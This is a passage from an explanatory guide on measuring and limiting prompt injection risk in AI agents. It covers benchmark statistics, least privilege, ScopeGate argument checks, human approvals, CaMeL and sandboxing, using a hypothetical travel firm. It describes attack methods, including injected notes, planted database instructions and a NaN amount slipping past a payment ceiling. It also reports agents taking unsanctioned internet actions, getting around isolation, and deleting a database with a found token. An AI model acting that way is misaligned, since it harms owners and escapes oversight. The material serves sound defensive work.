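Someone could easily put these figures in order and conclude that agents face a risk somewhere between 3% and more than half. But the tests counted different things:

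| Test | What it tested | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Whole tasks with simulated tools | A change in the simulated environment | Depends on the attacks used |
| b3 | Single calls to a model | A score from 0 to 1 for how close the output came to the attacker's aim | A comparison of 34 models |
| Gray Swan's competition | 13 models, with people attacking | The harmful action, and hiding it from the user | About 3.2% of attempts succeeded |
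| ENT-IPI Bench | Eight models doing office work | Failure in a scenario | Every frontier model failed in most scenarios |
| OpenAI's indirect injection test | GPT-6 Sol | Robustness | 97.13% |

Gray Swan's rate would presumably be higher if attackers had not needed to hide the action. It is also measured per attempt, including clumsy attempts by people still learning, while Cohen and Segal's result is measured per scenario. An attacker who fails 99 times in a scenario and then succeeds has a success rate of 1% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

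The attacker's skill matters as much as the model. In tests on AgentDojo, Liang and colleagues got a success rate of 41.5% with attacks written by hand, 52.7% with an existing automated tool and 79.2% with their own. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the attacker, and a low one may mean only that the attacks were weak.

Even results from one benchmark may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* has results for 29 models on 1,081 test items, but only 74% of the model-item pairs have been filled in, so two models' averages may come from different items. The safest comparison is between models that the same tester attacked in the same way, with the same tools and number of attempts.

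### What repetition does to a low rate

The formula for repeated emails also applies to test results. If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks, and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

With a success rate of 2.87%, as implied by OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, the chance would pass 50% after 24 attempts.

Besides independence, which real attacks lack, the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance. But the same average of 0.5% can come from very different agents:

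| How the 0.5% average arises | Chance of a success in 200 attempts at one randomly chosen task |
|---|---|
| Every attempt at every task has a 0.5% chance | 63% |
| Half the tasks have a 1% chance per attempt, and the rest are immune | 43% |
| One task in 200 always fails, and the rest are immune | 0.5% |

The agent in the last row looks by far the safest only if the attacker sticks to one task. An attacker who tried each of the 200 tasks once would be certain to find the weak one, so the tester should report the success rate for each task as well as the average. A weakness that an attacker can exploit every time is also the easiest to find and fix.

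A test in which every attack fails leaves some doubt about the true success rate too. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 200 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A report that no attack succeeded therefore means little without the number of attempts.

### Fixed attacks and tuned defences

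A developer can train a model on known attacks until it resists nearly all of them. If the final test uses similar attacks, the agent will score very well, but the score won't measure how it handles new ones. This is more likely with AgentDojo because it is so popular that developers of defences know its tasks well.

He and colleagues built PIPETTE, a system that finds attacks and trains agents to resist them. Its results show how large the gap between ready-made and revised attacks can be. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against the trained agents, while attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the revised attacks targeted 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already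 beaten an unprotected model, although a determined attacker would also look for such weak spots.

NIST's AI centre, CAISI, likewise concluded from its own experiments that tests need to be adaptive, even for systems that already resist known attacks. According to He and colleagues, "adaptive" can describe an attacker who knows how the defence works, or one who keeps revising an attack after seeing the result. An owner who reads that a product passed "adaptive testing" should ask whether both were true of the testers, and how many tries they had for each task.

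### Many copies of one attack

Testers sometimes report how many successful attacks they found. In November 2026, He and colleagues showed why this number can mislead. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282.

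The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on. Against the most successful attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. He and colleagues attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse the trick in different words. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these rewarded new wording rather than new methods, so thousands of successes could come from a few weaknesses.

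Duplicate attacks can distort a success rate in either direction. If a tester tries ten different attacks on an agent and one works, the rate is 10%. Adding 90 copies of an attack that fails lowers the rate to 1%, while adding 90 copies of the one that works instead raises it to 91%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Grouping successful attacks by a shared feature that the owner can change is the most useful approach for the owner. Suppose a tester gives the travel firm a list of 500 successful attacks, and in 480 of them a customer's note reached the tool that updates bookings. The firm has one main problem, and hiding the notes from the assistant should fix it. The other 20 may involve several separate problems and take longer to fix. After the fix, the tester should run all 500 again and then try some new attacks on the same tool.

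### Categories that nobody tested

Most injection benchmarks focus on harmful tool calls and stolen data. *FrontierBreach*, for example, covers data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. A model could do well on these tests and still be tricked into recommending a fake hotel or spending $300 answering an email.

The b3 benchmark is broader, since its list of attackers' aims includes planting content in answers, influencing decisions and denial of service. But it tests one model call at a time, and a large bill usually builds up over many calls. ResourceHijackBench tests whether an agent will use its owner's resources for a stranger, but mostly with direct requests rather than instructions hidden in a web page.

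The travel firm can fill some of these gaps with two tests that need no special skills or injected instructions. To test responses, it can put a few flattering pages about an invented hotel into the copy's search results and ask it for a recommendation. To test costs, it can give the copy a record that no tool can process and see when the harness stops the run.

Some categories may still go untested for lack of time or money. The assessor should mark these "not tested" in the results, because a reader could easily take a blank to mean a test that found nothing.

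## Limiting what the agent can do

Suppose the tests show that a customer's note can make the travel firm's assistant change somebody else's booking. Hiding the notes from the assistant would fix that problem, but the next attack may come through a hotel's website. The firm also needs general limits on what the assistant can do. These apply wherever the harmful text comes from, and they reduce the damage from the assistant's own mistakes.

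| When it acts | Control | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Fewer tools, narrower permissions, a separate identity, short-lived credentials | Prevent misuse of the permissions that remain |
| At the call | Rules in ordinary code, approval by a person | Catch a harmful call that follows the rules and looks normal |
| Around the run | Isolation | Prevent harm through connections the owner left open |
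| Afterwards | Logs, revocation, undo | Take back a leak |

### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's remedy for excessive agency is to give an agent fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions. The travel firm's assistant has more power than its work requires. Its drive tool can delete files, although staff only ask it to save new ones. Its service account can open the payroll folder. The assistant can also pay by card without anyone's approval.

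To apply least privilege, the owner has to find out what each task needs. The firm could look through a month of tool calls, remove every permission the assistant never used and see what problems staff report. Some jobs come up only once a year, so the firm also needs a quick way to grant a permission for a single job. That permission should expire automatically when the job ends.

| Tool | New limit | What staff lose |
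|---|---|---|
| Read shared drive | Contracts and price lists only | Answers from other files |
| Write to shared drive | Can add files to one folder, but not overwrite or delete | Automatic tidying |
| Update customer | Only the booking the employee has open | Bulk changes |
| Pay by company card | A single-use card for each purchase | A minute or two per purchase |
| Run code | A separate machine with no passwords and no internet | Scripts that use live data |

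### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical team that is short of time and lets a purchasing agent use an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority and changes to suppliers' bank details. The records mix chats, prompts and tool logs, and don't clearly show what happened. Bradshaw recommends that every agent have a named human sponsor, a limited mandate, narrow permissions, a stated level of autonomy and records good enough for an incident review.

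If the travel firm's assistant has its own account on each system, the firm can restrict or close that account without disrupting other programs. The harness should also pass along the identity of the employee who made the request, and a call should go ahead only if both the assistant and the employee are allowed to make it. The temporary worker then can't use the assistant to open the payroll folder, and the log shows who made each request.

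Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft and stray copies. PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a token it found in an unrelated file, which it couldn't have done if the token had expired. Expiry doesn't stop an injection during a run, because the agent's token is still valid then. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes permissions that can also be limited to a set number of uses. An agent that passes such a permission to another agent can narrow it but never widen it.

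Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to treat agents as "distinct principals", meaning account holders in their own right, according to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026). NIST has been publishing blog posts on the subject, but these aren't a standard that an assessor can check an agent against. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August for a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October. In August, the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

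### Permission to use a tool and authority for a call

Suppose an employee is working on customer 1041's trip, and the assistant calls "Update customer" for customer 2207. The assistant has permission to use the tool, and 2207 is a real customer number. But nobody asked for that change, so the assistant has no authority for this call.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for a check on such calls in the public code of three widely used frameworks for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. They may check the format, but an attacker's account number has the same format as a genuine one. Developers can add a check or a human approval step. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote server,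 which may have its own checks.

In a demonstration with a mock payment service, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call. It runs in ordinary code between the model and the tools, and asks:

1. Is the tool on the owner's list?
2. Does every restricted argument, such as an account number, have an approved value?
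3. Is any payment a finite number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the action must not happen twice, has the harness supplied a unique key for it?

ScopeGate refuses the call if any answer is no or if an error occurs. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why earlier calls had failed. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the defence and the prepared attacks, so these results don't show how well ScopeGate would block attacks written by other people.

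An earlier version refused any amount above the ceiling, but one prepared attack got through by giving the amount as "not a number" (NaN), a special value that is never greater than any limit. Rules should therefore state what is allowed, because a list of what is forbidden will have gaps.

The approved values must never come from the model, since an injection that changes the call could change them too. The travel firm's harness can take the customer number from the booking the employee has opened on screen. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, so the firm still needs a daily limit. The payment service also has to reject repeated keys, because ScopeGate checks only that a key is present. Payment mandates and ResGate apply similar checks to purchases and costly resources.

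What an agent should be allowed to do can also change during a run. In Microsoft's example, an agent is allowed to post meeting summaries in Slack, but that permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule that checks only the call's arguments would miss this, so the harness also has to track what the agent has read.

### Choosing what a person should approve

In Anthropic's test of approval requests, fewer than one in seven testers refused the dangerous command. This was a single test of one kind of work, so the rate may be quite different for an accounts clerk approving payments.

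Reviewers may stop reading approval requests, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) calls prompt fatigue. They may also read a request and be unable to tell that it is harmful. Asking for approval less often helps with prompt fatigue but doesn't make harmful requests easier to recognize.

At ten seconds per call, an employee at the travel firm would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to approve the assistant's 1,200 daily calls. If only 15 calls needed approval, the employee could spend 30 seconds on each and finish in under eight minutes.

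Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment would need confirmation if they involved untrusted data, and anything irreversible or visible to outsiders would need strong approval. This last group includes all email, which would mean 60 approvals a day at the travel firm. It makes more sense for the firm to use a rule wherever it can write one, and to ask a person only when the action is rare, hard to undo and possible to judge from what is on the screen.

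| Action | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the booking that is open | A rule | The harness knows which booking it is |
| Replying to an existing customer | A rule, with a daily limit | There are too many replies to read carefully |
| Emailing a new address | A person | It is less common, and the firm can't take it back |
| Buying a 299-euro printer | A person | The employee knows what they asked for |
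| Changing a supplier's bank details | Staff, without the assistant | Nobody can tell from a screen whose account it is |

An approval should cover one exact call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) argues that software should be able to check an authorisation's scope, and that an informal statement that somebody approved an action isn't enough. If the employee approves a printer at 299 euros from one shop, a change of shop or price should cancel the approval. The firm can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a request to pay an invented supplier and counting how many reviewers refuse it.

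### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

With rules and approvals, the model has already read the untrusted text when it proposes a call. CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the possible calls before any model reads that text. It uses a version of the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem and builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two language models.

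Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the check-in time in a hotel's email and send it to a customer, Ms Lopez.

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the time, looks up Ms Lopez's address and sends her the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
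3. To extract the time, the interpreter gives the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it. Any value derived from the email keeps the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the owner's rules. One rule might forbid sending a passport number to anyone but its owner.

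If the email contains an instruction to forward every booking to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it but can't send anything. It can still return the wrong check-in time.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the calls in a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, for example if the plan says to book a second hotel when the first is full. It can also change the values in a call, which is why CaMeL needs the rules about labels. The guarantee holds only if the request is safe, so an employee can defeat it by pasting a stranger's email into the request.

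### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

| Test | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fell from 61.9% to 30.9% |
| AssetOpsBench, average of five models | Fell by 21.6 percentage points |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 only | Fell by 13.4 percentage points |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, after turning on CaMeL's rules | Fell by about half |

The first result comes from *Twin Agent* (2026), in which CaMeL also reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero. *Twin Agent* gave the planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten. The original study reported about 35% with ten attempts, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the loss.

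Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the AssetOpsBench tests, in which several agents work together on 112 professional tasks. They used no rules about labels, so the losses come from the planning method alone. The last row, from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), shows that such rules can also cause substantial losses.

Tasks fail partly because the planner has to write its program without seeing any results. It needs a description of the form each tool's output will take, which developers have to write for every tool. Some tasks can't be planned this way at all. If an employee says "do whatever the hotel's email asks", the steps are in text that the planner isn't allowed to read.

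### Later work on CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill et al. built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent included database text in its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The second agent therefore followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

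The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The change reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

Other researchers have found gaps in CaMeL's labels. A program can reveal a secret by what it doesn't do, but CaMeL labels only the steps that run. Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a retry loop that doesn't track labels, so a secret could leak gradually over many retries. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that some plans remain unsafe if labels follow data but not the decisions based on it. That analysis did not cover CaMeL's strict mode, which is intended to deal with this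 problem.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative called LLMbda, with computer-checked proofs that its labels control the flow of information. The proofs don't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for such agents averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent to a malicious site, because the plan already included clicking on cookie notices. Rules about labels don't help much here, since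 the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

The travel firm could use CaMeL only for routine jobs, such as sending check-in times, that follow the same steps every day. CaMeL would probably hamper open-ended hotel research more, so that work could run in a separate session without access to customer records.

### Isolation around the run

Isolation means running the agent where it can reach only certain files, programs and networks. It matters most for the code tool, because a rule can check the command that starts a script but can't cover everything the script might do.

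An intact sandbox can still allow too much. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and the actions also included a campaign to persuade a maintainer to approve a change. The environment allowed internet access, so the agents didn't have to escape the sandbox to do any of this.

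Bhushan describes another case in which OpenAI's models did get around their isolation and reached other organisations' systems through shared infrastructure. The assessor should therefore test both what the sandbox allows and whether its barriers hold.

The travel firm could run the code tool on a temporary machine that contains only copies of the files for that job, and delete the machine afterwards. If the machine had no stored passwords and no internet access, a harmful script could ruin the copies but not the accounts. Any job that needs the internet would be subject to the earlier rules on outgoing traffic.

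### Logs, revocation and undo

For each call, the log should record who asked, what the model proposed, which rule or person allowed it, and what changed. It should also include refused calls, because twenty refused attempts to open other customers' records would be a warning even though no data got out.

To cut off an agent, the owner stops the harness and revokes the agent's credentials. Some services keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, which is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes. The firm should practise the cutoff with a test account and time how long each service takes to reject the token. In a real incident, the repairs listed in the inventory's "undo" column should wait until the agent is cut off, since a running agent could reverse them.

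### The Agent Control Standard

Each company that builds agents has its own way of adding checks, so an owner with agents from several suppliers may have to write the same rule several times. The Agent Control Standard, which Michael Bargury of Zenity helped create, aims to provide a common way to add checks. It defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform pauses so that other software can check what is about to happen. That software can allow, deny or modify the action. Hooks cover events such as receiving input, calling a tool, saving a memory, running code and starting another agent. The standard also covers logs and inventories of what an agent contains.

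Version 0.1.0 of the standard came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), whose company contributed to it. By September, its creators had donated it to OWASP. A group was still working on agent identity and short-lived credentials when the standard launched.

Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. It defines eight checkpoints and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. The Cloud Security Alliance has been working with another specification, AARM, which includes approvals and receipts for actions (*Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*). If a supplier says that its agent supports "ACS", the assessor should ask which one and which version. None of these specifications corrects a bad rule, and a hook can't check a call that bypasses it.

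### Train the model or limit its reach?

Most controls in this section assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. Some developers put more weight on making successful attacks rare, as OpenAI does through training its models against injections and Anthropic through Claude Code's auto mode.

Recent results support this view. When tested without CaMeL by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. CaMeL could therefore prevent very few attacks on these two models, yet it lowered their task completion on AssetOpsBench by an average of 13.4 points. Training also helps with decisions for which nobody can write a suitable rule, such as whether a hotel's reviews are believable.

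These tests used fixed attacks, so they are limited evidence for relying on training. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may not hold against attackers who adapt. The protection from training also varies greatly between models. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic reports, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. An owner who switches to a cheaper model could lose much of the protection without changing any settings.

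OWASP advises owners to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and what its output can reach. Microsoft similarly calls system prompts, the owner's standing instructions to a model, useful but not enforceable.

A developer can use both approaches, as OpenAI does by also offering Lockdown Mode. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) compares the two kinds of defence to a car's brakes and seatbelts and a driver who notices hazards, all of which are needed.

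*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises what companies and other organisations told the US government about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established security practices still matter but need adapting. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). AI 800-5 reports respondents' opinions, so an owner can't cite it as a ruling by NIST.

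The practical question is how much usefulness to give up for limits when the model already resists most attacks. Suppose the travel firm receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, and each success costs 5,000 euros without a spending limit or 300 euros with one:

| | No spending limit | 300-euro limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model resists 97% of attacks | 150,000 euros | 9,000 euros |
| Model resists 99.9% of attacks | 5,000 euros | 300 euros |

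In this invented example, the better model helps more than the limit, and using both helps far more than using either alone. But the model's 99.9% could fall as soon as somebody finds a new trick, while the 300-euro limit would stay the same. The firm should therefore rely on fixed limits for payments, deletions and customer data, where one successful attack could cause a large loss. It has to rely more on the model for tasks such as recommending hotels, because no permission setting can separate good recommendations from bad ones.
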